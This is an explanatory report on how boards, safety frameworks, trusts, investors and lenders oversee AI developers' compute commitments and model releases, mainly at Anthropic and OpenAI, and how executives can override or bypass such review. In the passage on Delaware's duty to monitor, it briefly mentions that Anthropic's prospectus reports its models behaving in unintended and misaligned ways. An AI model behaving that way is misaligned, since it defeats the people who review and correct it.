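# Oversight of AI developers' spending and scaling decisions, and how it is overridden

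## What is decided when an AI developer scales up, and who has a say?

AI developers are companies that build large AI models. Two of the biggest are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Much of the progress in these models has come from compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run them, or time on that hardware. A scaling decision is a choice to scale up by buying more compute, starting or continuing a larger training run (the computation that produces or further trains a model), or putting a more capable model to use.

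Scaling decisions are expensive and, by the developers' own account, risky. Anthropic's commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, had reached about $900 billion by November 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). In its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, Anthropic also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from AI systems that people misuse or let run with too much autonomy, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reported. An overseer is any person or body, inside or outside the company, whose job is to review a scaling decision. An overseer's influence depends on when it sees the decision and what happens if it says no.

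### Boards, managers and owners

Management means the chief executive and the other executives who run the company day to day. The board of directors ranks above management. It picks the chief executive, can dismiss them, and usually approves the largest transactions. Shareholders own the company and ordinarily elect the board. In the post that introduced its Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic explained that by default only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, which puts pressure on a board to serve shareholders' financial interests. People who own no shares have none of these powers, even if they object to a model the company plans to build.

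A controlling shareholder is a person or group with enough votes to win a shareholder vote whatever the other owners want. According to the prospectus in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company belonging to the seven co-founders will hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Four of the seven founders are enough to settle an ordinary question, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. But the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects a majority of the directors. On Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

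Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose. Its directors can legally turn down a profitable release, but this legal form does not require them to, and it gives the public no vote. Anthropic conceded in the same post that the form does not make directors accountable to the public, and gave this as its reason for adding the trust.

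A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards and who approves. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar. Developers can revise the frameworks they write, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, is the ninth version.

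### Six decisions

Scaling up involves at least six decisions, and companies rarely give all of them to the same people. The pairings of decisions and decision-makers here are typical but vary between companies. Developers publish far more about how they release models than about how they allocate chips.

| Decision | Usual decider | Usual reviewer | What the reviewer has to go on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
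| Signing a compute commitment | Chief executive and finance chief | Board, lenders, investors | Revenue forecasts and contract terms |
| Dividing compute among teams | Chief executive and research heads | Seldom anyone outside management | Competing requests from teams |
| Starting a training run | Research heads, with the chief executive for the largest runs | Safety staff, where the framework calls for it | Predictions, since no model exists yet |
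| Continuing or resuming a run | Research heads | Safety and security staff | Tests on a partly trained model, reports of incidents |
| Internal deployment | Management | Safety staff | Tests on the trained model |
| Public release | Chief executive | Safety committee or board, sometimes a public authority | Test results and planned safeguards |

A compute commitment is a contract that binds a developer to pay for future compute, often whether or not the developer uses it. Developers sign years ahead partly because data centres take years to build and partly because late buyers pay more. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. It attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of short-term compute, which costs significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts, along with a $2.0 billion charge for a donation programme (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic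 swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

AI developers divide their compute among serving customers, building the next model and safety research, and this division gets little attention outside the companies. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models. Kahn mentions no outside approval of that split, and a private company would not normally need any.

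Starting a training run and continuing it are separate decisions because the evidence changes in between. Nobody can test the model before the run, but halfway through, staff can test a partial version and stop if they dislike the results. Anthropic's framework used to imply that the company would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, but version 3.0 dropped that language in February 2026, as Williams and Freund explain. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it thinks fit, so the choice stays with management and an overseer has nothing to enforce.

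Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to Mint, so a new model can do consequential work before any customer sees it. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which assess the dangers from its models every three to six months. They cover an internally deployed model only when Anthropic itself determines that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models.

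A developer can restrict who uses a model without withholding it entirely. Observer reported that on 9 November 2026 Anthropic released two variants of one underlying model and limited one of them, Claude Mythos 5.2, to organisations that had passed its vetting. A reviewer with the power to narrow a release can ask for a restriction like this instead of a refusal.

### Advice, notice, consent and veto

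Overseers differ most in what happens when they object. An overseer with a right of advice gives an opinion, but the decider may go ahead regardless. If an overseer has a right of notice, the decider must tell it about the decision but need not wait for an answer. Notice is weak on its own and more useful to an overseer that also has some other power. For example, Anthropic must notify the Long-Term Benefit Trust of certain actions that could significantly alter the company, and the trust can remove directors.

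Consent means that a decision cannot take effect until the overseer, called an approval body, agrees to it. Veto means that the decision takes effect unless the overseer objects. People use the two words loosely because a refusal stops the decision either way, but the results differ when the overseer doesn't respond. An understaffed committee that never gets round to a proposal blocks it under a consent rule and lets it through under a veto rule.

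Anthropic's framework mixes these rights. Since April 2026, according to Anthropic's summary, the company has had to brief the trust regularly and get its approval for the choice of outside reviewers, and the trust has been able to request outside review of a Risk Report. The board and the trust must also approve a Risk Report if Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, roughly the danger that a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. This approval covers only the report, and is required only when Anthropic relies on that argument. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could add a requirement for board sign-off before it deploys any model above a certain capability level. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board can require safeguards or halt a release, which is closer to a veto.

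### Override and bypass

An override is a decision that goes ahead despite an overseer's refusal, or after someone has replaced the overseer or changed its rule to permit the decision. A bypass is a decision that goes ahead without the required review, or after a review in which the reviewers had too little time or accurate information.

Suppose a safety committee must consent to the release of any model above a capability threshold. If the committee refuses and the chief executive releases the model anyway, the chief executive has overridden the committee. The board also overrides the refusal if it replaces two committee members and gets consent the following week, or raises the threshold so that the model no longer needs consent. The company bypasses the committee if it labels the release a "preview" and never asks for consent, or if it gives the committee 400 pages on the evening before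 launch.

Outsiders are more likely to spot an override than a bypass, because an override tends to leave evidence, such as a recorded refusal, a departure or an amended policy. After a bypass, the minutes may show an approval that the committee gave in good faith, based on bad information.

Some cases that look like overrides are not. A chief executive who rejects advice has not overridden the adviser, because the adviser had no power to refuse. Changing a rule is also not an override if no decision is waiting on the change. Anthropic weakened a rule when it removed its pause language, but that becomes an override only if Anthropic then goes ahead with a model that the old text would have stopped. Even this would be hard to establish because, as Williams and Freund point out, the old policy had a clause letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them.

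### An invented timeline

An imaginary developer, Larkfield, signs a contract for a new data centre 24 months before it plans to train a model there. It agrees to pay $10 billion, with $1 billion due in instalments during construction and the rest at $150 million a month for 60 months after delivery. Larkfield owes all of it whether or not it uses the chips. The training run takes four months and the first round of safety tests takes one. Staff then use the model internally for two months before release.

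| Month | Event | Paid so far | Still owed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Larkfield signs the contract | $0 | $10.0bn |
| 24 | Data centre opens, training run starts | $1.0bn | $9.0bn |
| 28 | Run ends, safety tests start | $1.6bn | $8.4bn |
| 29 | Internal deployment | $1.75bn | $8.25bn |
| 31 | Public release | $2.05bn | $7.95bn |

The first safety review of the model happens in month 28. By then Larkfield has paid $1.6 billion of the $10 billion contract, and it owes the remaining $8.4 billion whatever the reviewers find. The board had no test results when it approved the contract, because the model did not exist yet. If the reviewers hold the model back for six months, another $900 million falls due during the delay. If Larkfield tested a partly trained version in month 26, it would have paid $300 million less by that point, but it would still be committed to the full $10 billion,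 as it has been since it signed.

Real contracts are much larger and a little easier to get out of. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (IBTimes UK, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 80% of an earlier Anthropic estimate, $518 billion over a decade, was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. At that ratio, Larkfield could still get out of $2 billion. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic also expects to pay SpaceXAI, one of its suppliers, about $3.1 billion a month once all the contracted capacity arrives, which it expects in December 2026. Six months would total about $18.6 billion.

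The example overstates the pressure on Larkfield in one respect, because a data centre can run more than one model. Larkfield could use the chips to serve older models, do safety research or train something else, so a six-month hold does not waste $900 million. The hold does cost Larkfield the revenue it expected from the new model, while it still has bills to pay. Kahn describes this mismatch at Anthropic, which must pay for much of its compute whether or not it uses it, while many of its customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. How serious the mismatch is depends on how much cash the company has. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's count, against $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year to September 2027, so a delay of a few months would probably not threaten its solvency.

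### Can the company pay, and is the model acceptable?

The financial reviewers who decide whether the company can pay are usually not the safety reviewers who decide whether the model is acceptable. In Larkfield's case, the two reviews are more than two years apart.

A report in Mint, which relied on unnamed people, describes scrutiny of OpenAI's spending on purely financial grounds. According to the report, finance chief Sarah Friar told other executives that she worried about paying for future computing contracts if revenue grew too slowly, and directors questioned chief executive Sam Altman's efforts to secure yet more compute. OpenAI had by then committed to about $600 billion of future spending. Altman and Friar called any suggestion of a division between them "ridiculous". If the report is right, the directors' questions were a real check on scaling. But the concerns it describes are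 about revenue, costs and readiness for a stock market listing, and it doesn't mention anyone asking what the compute would be used to train.

Anthropic's prospectus comes closest to putting the two questions together. In it, the company says that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and separately warns that fixed infrastructure costs could strain its liquidity if growth slows, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported. In the amended version of 2 November 2026, Anthropic gives a figure of $895.4 billion for commitments and warns that it "may imminently meet" its framework's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress, according to Rijo. Yet neither the press accounts of the prospectus nor Anthropic's public summary of its framework mentions a body that weighs the two questions together, for instance by asking,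 before the company commits to computing capacity, what safeguards the models trained on it would need. This finding is limited to one company, since OpenAI filed its share-sale papers confidentially, as CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported, and there is no public prospectus to compare. Any board can also discuss both questions in private.

The board is the obvious body to consider the two questions together, since it handles large contracts and, at Anthropic, some Risk Reports. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has less opportunity to do so. When Anthropic introduced the trust, it said it did not expect the trustees to intervene in "ordinary commercial strategy", but it did not specify whether a compute contract counts as that or as one of the major actions that require notice. In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years. If that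 agreement counts as ordinary commercial strategy, the trust can influence it only through the directors it elects.

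## How do boards, investors and lenders review spending on compute?

A board usually controls large contracts through a delegation policy, which sets how much each executive can commit without further approval. For example, the head of infrastructure might be able to approve up to $50 million and the chief executive up to $500 million, with anything larger going to the directors. These figures are hypothetical because companies seldom publish their limits. The policy's wording matters as much as the numbers. If the limit applies to each contract, management can stay under it by splitting one purchase into five. If it covers purchases but not leases, the directors may never vote on a 20-year data centre lease.

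For a contract above the limit, management sends the directors a proposal with the contract's price, length and exit terms, and a forecast of the revenue from the extra compute. A committee of directors, often the audit or finance committee, reviews the proposal with the chief financial officer and sometimes with outside advisers. The committee can ask for a more pessimistic forecast, a smaller contract or a later start. It then makes a recommendation, and the whole board votes on whether to approve the contract, normally by simple majority.

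The forecast is the hardest part to review, because the executives who want the compute usually write it and it extends far into the future. Anthropic links its recent revenue to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Rijo reported that Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so a director who had dismissed a forecast of twelvefold growth would have been wrong. OpenAI's revenue, by contrast, fell short of the company's targets.

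### What the courts check

Shareholders who think a contract was reckless can sue the directors who approved it. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware courts start from the business judgment rule, a presumption that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed the decision was good for the company. Unless the shareholders rebut that presumption, the judge does not consider whether the decision was wise.

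A shareholder can defeat the presumption by showing that most of the directors had a personal stake in the deal, or that they were grossly negligent in informing themselves. In Smith v. Van Gorkom (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union grossly negligent and held them liable. They had approved the sale of the company at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute talk by the chief executive and without seeing any documents that justified the price. The state's legislature then let companies shield their directors from damages for carelessness, and most large companies do so.

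Courts review how directors made a decision, not whether it was a good one. Directors who read the forecast behind a compute contract, question it and take advice are fairly safe from liability, even if the contract ruins the company. Judges doubt their ability to assess business risks in hindsight. Shareholders can also spread their money over many companies and may want bold decisions, which directors would avoid if they had to pay for each failure. In 2009 a Delaware court dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors had ignored warning signs about subprime mortgages, because failing to foresee a business loss is not a breach of duty. Courts would probably treat a losing bet on data centres the same way.

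Directors also have a duty to monitor, which comes from the Caremark case of 1996. They must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious problems to the board, and they must not consciously ignore what they learn from it. Shareholders rarely win on this ground, but in Marchand v. Barnhill (2019) Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder's lawsuit go ahead. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the shareholder's complaint, the board had no food safety committee, did not regularly discuss food safety and did not require managers to report food safety problems to it. The court reasoned that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

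Nobody knows yet whether a court would treat model safety the same way. Anthropic would find it hard to argue that model safety is a minor subject because, as Mint noted, the first of the 88 risk factors in its prospectus is that its models have behaved in unintended and misaligned ways. But even a strict reading of Marchand would only oblige the board to have a reporting system and pay attention to it, so the board could hear about a danger, discuss it and still sign the compute contract.

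Directors of a public benefit corporation have some extra protection. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company's directors must weigh the interests of people its conduct affects, as well as profit and its stated purpose. Delaware law accepts almost any balance that informed directors without a conflict of interest could sensibly strike, so refusing a profitable contract on safety grounds carries about as little legal risk for them as signing it. At a listed company, shareholders with at least $2 million of stock can sue over the balance, but people affected by the company's conduct cannot unless they also own shares.

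### A contract with and without a way out

Directors can often do more good by changing a contract than by refusing it. Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer from the earlier timeline, has grown and wants to sign a contract for compute that costs $12 billion a year, whether or not Larkfield uses it. Management expects the compute to support $18 billion of revenue a year. Larkfield would have 80% of that revenue, or $14.4 billion, left after every cost except compute, and $2.4 billion after paying for the compute.

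If revenue comes in 20% below plan, at $14.4 billion, Larkfield has $11.52 billion left to pay a compute bill that is still $12 billion, so it loses $0.48 billion. It breaks even at $15 billion of revenue, about 17% below plan.

A director proposes instead that Larkfield commit to half the capacity, for $6 billion a year, and take an option on the other half, which it could use or drop once it knew how much customers wanted. Larkfield would pay the supplier a fee for the option of 5% of that half's price, or $0.3 billion a year.

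| | All capacity committed | Half held as an option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Planned year:** revenue | $18.0bn | $18.0bn |
| Left before compute | $14.4bn | $14.4bn |
| Compute and fee | $12.0bn | $12.3bn |
| Result | $2.4bn gain | $2.1bn gain |
| **Weak year:** revenue | $14.4bn | $9.0bn |
| Left before compute | $11.52bn | $7.2bn |
| Compute and fee | $12.0bn | $6.3bn |
| Result | $0.48bn loss | $0.9bn gain |

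In the weak year, Larkfield drops the option. Half the capacity still serves $9 billion of revenue, and the company makes a profit of $0.9 billion instead of a loss, which is an improvement of $1.38 billion. In the planned year, it takes up the option and is worse off by the $0.3 billion fee. On average, the option pays for itself if the chance of a weak year is above roughly 18%.

The table leaves out the $5.4 billion of business that Larkfield turns away in the weak year. Some of those customers would go to a competitor and stay there. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) describes the same two-sided risk at Anthropic, which loses revenue if it adds capacity too late and pays for idle machines if demand arrives later than expected.

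A supplier may also refuse to sell such an option when compute is scarce, or charge much more than 5% for it. Anthropic's largest contracts give it little room to cut spending. If it spends less than it promised with Google, it has to pay Google the difference, and its Amazon contract has similar terms, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Its closest equivalent to an option is its agreement with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, which either company can cancel with 90 days' notice. At the expected $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would owe about $9.3 billion after giving notice. SpaceXAI can also use the clause to take the compute away.

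An option would also help a safety reviewer, because it would move half of Larkfield's decision to a later date, when there might be a model to test. But the finance staff would normally decide whether to take up the option by looking at demand, so it is possible that no one would look at the tests first.

### OpenAI's doubts about its own spending

OpenAI's board and its finance chief, Friar, both supported the compute deals that Altman signed in 2025. Friar began to worry and the directors began to ask questions only later, Mint reported in April 2026. ChatGPT's growth slowed towards the end of 2025. The company missed its goal of a billion weekly users by the end of the year and its annual revenue target for ChatGPT, and it missed several monthly revenue targets in early 2026.

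OpenAI's directors lost most of their power once the company signed the 2025 deals. Before then, they could have refused the deals. By the spring of 2026, their only options on spending were to question the next deal or try to buy the company out of an old one. They could also have dismissed Altman, as an earlier board did in November 2023, though he was back within days.

Altman and Friar denied any division and said they were "totally aligned on buying as much compute as we can". It is hard to know how much weight to give this, because executives who are preparing to sell shares have good reason to deny a quarrel, and people who talk to reporters anonymously may have reasons to exaggerate one.

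Mint wrote that the scrutiny was constraining Altman's ambitions, but it named no contract that OpenAI had cancelled, shrunk or renegotiated as a result. The company was cutting costs elsewhere, for instance by dropping its video app Sora. By July, it was showing investors a larger figure for planned compute spending than the $600 billion in the April report. The directors may have stopped some deals before they were announced, but outsiders would have no way of knowing.

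The clearer change was OpenAI's decision to delay its stock market listing to 2027. Friar had reservations about listing in 2026 because she thought the company's internal controls were not ready, while Altman wanted to move faster. Her advice may not have been the reason for the delay, since investors had also become nervous about AI spending by then.

In December, The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported that OpenAI's spending had accelerated sharply in the second half of the year. The $45 billion cash burn (cash going out minus cash coming in) was roughly 80% above the company's original forecast, which implies a forecast of about $25 billion. The figures come from people familiar with OpenAI's finances, and the company did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about them, according to CNA (2026).

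OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter and an operating loss of about $13.5 billion, including stock-based compensation, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026), which drew partly on the Financial Times. The company expects revenue to triple from $35 billion in 2026 to about $105 billion in 2027, but still to burn another $40 billion in cash that year.

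The overrun is better evidence about OpenAI's forecasts than about whether the directors' questions failed. The company misjudged one year's cash needs by $20 billion, and it is asking its directors to approve contracts based on what it expects to happen in 2030. OpenAI had probably signed many of the contracts behind the 2026 bills before the directors asked any questions, and cash burn includes salaries and every other cost.

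### Why the published totals disagree

Figures for OpenAI's spending on compute range from $600 billion to $1.4 trillion. Altman gave the largest in November 2025, when he wrote that the company was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. Mint reported in October that OpenAI had since raised its projection to around $750 billion through 2030. A July 2026 presentation, which the Financial Times described in September, included a figure of $856 billion. That figure probably covers 2026 to 2030, since the cash forecast in the same presentation does.

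| Total | Date | Period | Average per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1.4tn | November 2025 | About eight years | $175bn |
| $600bn | February 2026 | To 2030 | $120bn |
| About $750bn | Later in 2026 | Through 2030 | $150bn |
| $856bn | July 2026 | Probably 2026–2030 | $171bn |

The averages treat the last three totals as covering five years. On that basis, the cut from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion was much smaller than it looks, because the $600 billion covers fewer years, and by July OpenAI had nearly returned to its original yearly pace. The comparison is rough because spending usually rises over time, so the first five years of the original plan would have cost less than five times its yearly average.

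The gap between $750 billion and $856 billion is harder to explain. The two totals may start in different years or count different costs, and OpenAI has no public prospectus that would settle it. The totals also mix commitments, which a supplier can go to court over, with projections, which OpenAI can revise at any time. Mint's April report called the $600 billion "commitments", while CNBC called it a target.

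Anthropic's totals are easier to reconcile because it has published a prospectus. The $518 billion estimate comes from a draft that Reuters saw in September. CNA's breakdown lists $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and $161.2 billion for leases of equipment from Broadcom, a chip company. These total $413.7 billion, which matches the 80% share that Anthropic cannot easily get out of. The rest was up to $84.5 billion for SpaceXAI, which was largely cancellable, and more than $20 billion for the chipmaker AMD.

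Reports on the public filing of 26 October counted different parts of it. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gave $417 billion of future leases. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, which relays a Fortune article, added between $125 billion and $150 billion of capacity that Anthropic had reserved for 2028 to 2031. Mint counted more than $475 billion of capacity agreements, or more than $750 billion with chip leases included. Tom's Hardware calculated a total of roughly $800 billion. MarketWatch's total was $807 billion, but IBTimes UK warned that this figure combined firm commitments with spending that might never happen.

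| Total | Date | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $518bn | September draft | Deals with six suppliers, some of them cancellable |
| $417bn | 26 October filing | Future leases of compute and infrastructure |
| Roughly $800bn | Late October | Outlets' own sums of firm and possible spending |
| $895.4bn | 2 November amendment | All signed purchase commitments and leases, to 2045 |
| $900.9bn | Later in November | An updated total, about half of it due through 2030 |

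Anthropic's own figure of $895.4 billion excludes some possible payments. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements without fixed amounts. If Anthropic paid all of it, the total would pass $1.05 trillion.

Anthropic's $900.9 billion covers signed obligations that run to 2045, of which only about $450 billion falls due through 2030. OpenAI's $856 billion is spending it expects, probably by 2030. The two totals therefore don't show that the companies have promised about the same amount.

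The size of Anthropic's commitments does not prove that its board was careless. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five biggest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything, more than twice the company's second-quarter revenue pace of $46 billion a year. One quarter later, that pace had risen to $68 billion. Anthropic can afford the commitments if its growth continues for a few more years, and the directors who approved them were betting that it would.

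### What investors and lenders can refuse

Investors and lenders can withhold their money without needing a vote, or provide it in tranches, which are instalments that depend on conditions. When OpenAI raised $40 billion in 2025, the round was to shrink to $30 billion if the company did not restructure into an independent for-profit company by the end of the year, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI funding round could be cut by $10 billion*. The whole cut would have come from SoftBank, the Japanese investment group that led the round. OpenAI completed a restructuring that October.

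A condition like this gives an investor leverage, but SoftBank used it to make OpenAI easier to invest in, not to influence how fast the company scaled up. With $10 billion at stake, OpenAI had a reason to change its structure, which required the approval of its other overseers. Some of the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March 2026 was also conditional on specific agreements with partners, Mint reported in April.

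In the autumn of 2026 investors pushed back on the size and valuation of OpenAI's funding round. OpenAI had sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. It reduced this to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion after some investors cut their allocations, according to CNA's *OpenAI cuts funding target by $10 billion, FT reports*. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Funding Target Cut By $10 Billion As AI Slumps* reported that the largest participant was likely to be a group from the United Arab Emirates that includes the state-backed fund MGX. In early December OpenAI was still trying to close the round and had given investors more time.

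This is the closest OpenAI has recently come to being refused funding. The direct effect was small, since the missing $10 billion would cover less than three months of cash burn at the 2026 rate. A refusal matters more if the next investors take it as a warning. According to Dina, two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless the mood improved.

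Lenders care more about getting their money back than about growth, so they are more cautious reviewers. A loan agreement can require the borrower to keep a minimum amount of cash, limit its other debts or reach a construction milestone before the next instalment. If the borrower breaks the terms, the lender can often demand early repayment. OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes its borrowing expensive.

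Anthropic has agreed to loan terms that become more expensive if its revenue falls short. It can issue Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can swap for shares, to cover lease payments. The interest rate is 9%, but it rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, another relay of a Fortune article. The higher rate would add $1.68 billion a year in interest on the full amount. In that case, Broadcom could also convert the notes at 85% of the market price, so $100 of debt would buy about $118 of shares.

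Terms like these could work against a safety review. If Anthropic held back a model and lost enough revenue to miss the conditions, its debt would become more expensive just when it had less money coming in. The summary of the deal does not include revenue thresholds, so it is impossible to say how long a delay would have to last to have this effect. Holding back one model for a few weeks seems unlikely to be enough.

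Shareholders of listed companies can sell their shares if they object to spending on compute. On 30 October 2026 the Nasdaq index of mostly technology companies fell 2.9% amid worries about AI spending. A year earlier Meta's shares had lost 11% in a day after it raised its forecast for capital spending, although it had also reported a tax charge of about $16 billion. In January 2026 Meta still forecast capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion for the year, far more than in 2025, and this time its shares rose because it also expected strong revenue. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, and Anthropic's founders have a majority on general matters, so unhappy shareholders cannot vote out the management at either company.

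A lower share price makes compute harder to pay for. A company valued at $1.5 trillion can raise $100 billion by selling a 6.7% stake, but at half that valuation it would have to sell 13.3%. Anthropic raised more than $100 billion when it listed in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. It was worth about $1.4 trillion by early December, a fall that has so far been too small to give it much reason to slow down.

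### Vehicles and supplier finance

Boards, investors and lenders all need to know what a company owes, and some ways of paying for compute make that difficult. One is the special-purpose vehicle, a separate company set up to borrow money, buy a data centre or chips, and rent them to the developer, so that the developer pays rent instead of borrowing. If accounting rules treat the vehicle as independent, its debt does not appear on the developer's balance sheet, the statement of what a company owns and owes.

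Meta financed its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana this way in October 2025. Funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, took 80% of a joint venture that would develop the site for about $27 billion, and Meta kept 20%. Meta rents the buildings on an initial four-year lease with options to extend. It also guaranteed part of the buildings' value for the first 16 years, so it may have to compensate the venture if it leaves and they are worth less than the guaranteed amount.

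Under American accounting rules, a company must add a vehicle's debts to its own if it directs the vehicle's most important activities and stands to gain or lose significantly from them. Meta concluded that it did not meet this test, so investors who look only at its reported debt will miss the venture's borrowing. They can find the lease and the guarantee in the notes to the accounts, but they must judge for themselves whether Meta could really leave a $27 billion data centre after four years.

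Anthropic's suppliers have set up similar arrangements for chips. In June 2026, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described a debt deal of about $36 billion for a vehicle that would buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic, reportedly off the balance sheet. A $63 billion deal followed on 26 October, the day of the public filing. Under that deal, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company that buys Broadcom chips and networking equipment and leases them to Anthropic.

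Broadcom guarantees part of the second deal. If Anthropic stops paying and the lenders sell the equipment, Broadcom covers any gap between the sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding amount. For example, if $40 billion were outstanding, the guaranteed amount would be $29 billion. If the equipment then sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $14 billion, and the lenders would lose $11 billion instead of $25 billion. Broadcom's total exposure could reach about $43 billion.

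The guarantee lowers the lenders' risk, so they have less reason to examine Anthropic closely. Broadcom bears the remaining risk, but as a supplier it earns money when Anthropic buys more. Gil Luria of the investment bank D.A. Davidson told Fortune that Broadcom needs such arrangements to compete with Nvidia, which also helps some of its large customers get financing. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, thinks these arrangements may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

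Other suppliers have the same mixed interests. Broadcom, Google and Amazon could together provide up to $77 billion of financing to Anthropic. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, sell it compute, resell Claude and compete with it, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* explains. They probably know more about its compute than any other investor. But an investor that also supplies compute loses sales if it advises Anthropic to buy less. Anthropic warned in the draft prospectus that these companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own.

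Anthropic had to publish a table of its contractual obligations when it went public. The table was blank in the first confidential draft of its prospectus, five confidential amendments and the October filing, according to National Law Review. Anthropic filled it in on 2 November, less than a month before its shares began trading. OpenAI has postponed its listing and has not had to publish one. Its directors can ask management for the full list of obligations, but a lender to a single data centre may see only the contracts for that site.

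## Who appoints and removes the overseers?

A director can refuse a compute contract or a model release only while on the board. Shareholders normally choose the directors. At Anthropic and OpenAI, most or all of that power belongs to a separate body whose job is to protect the company's mission. At Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, the founders have enough votes to choose the directors themselves.

### Anthropic's five classes of share

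The voting structure in Anthropic's prospectus took effect when its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that the company and its co-founders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above the advertised range of $70 to $78. That sale raised $81.3 billion, and a private sale to investors including Google, Microsoft, AMD and Nvidia raised another $26 billion. The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, and trading opened at a valuation of $2.01 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026).

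The buyers in Anthropic's public sale got about 5% of the company at the offer price. They would have had little say over the directors even if every share carried the same vote, but Anthropic has five classes of shares, and they do not all carry the same vote.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
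| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company of the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

Classes F and T consist of one share each. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the seven founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, which together make up roughly 10% of the company. Their 50.1% majority doesn't depend on that stake. They would keep that majority even after giving away 80% of the stake, as each has pledged to do, or if Anthropic issued billions of new shares.

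Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. A majority normally decides how to use the Class F share, though some decisions need more than a majority. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore normally needs three other founders to agree with him. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, has no part in the arrangement.

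If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose six founders vote and split three to three on a board candidate, while Class A shareholders favour the candidate by 60% to 40%. The Class F votes then also split 60 to 40, and the candidate wins. This is the only situation in which public shareholders can decide an election, and it cannot arise when all seven founders vote yes or no.

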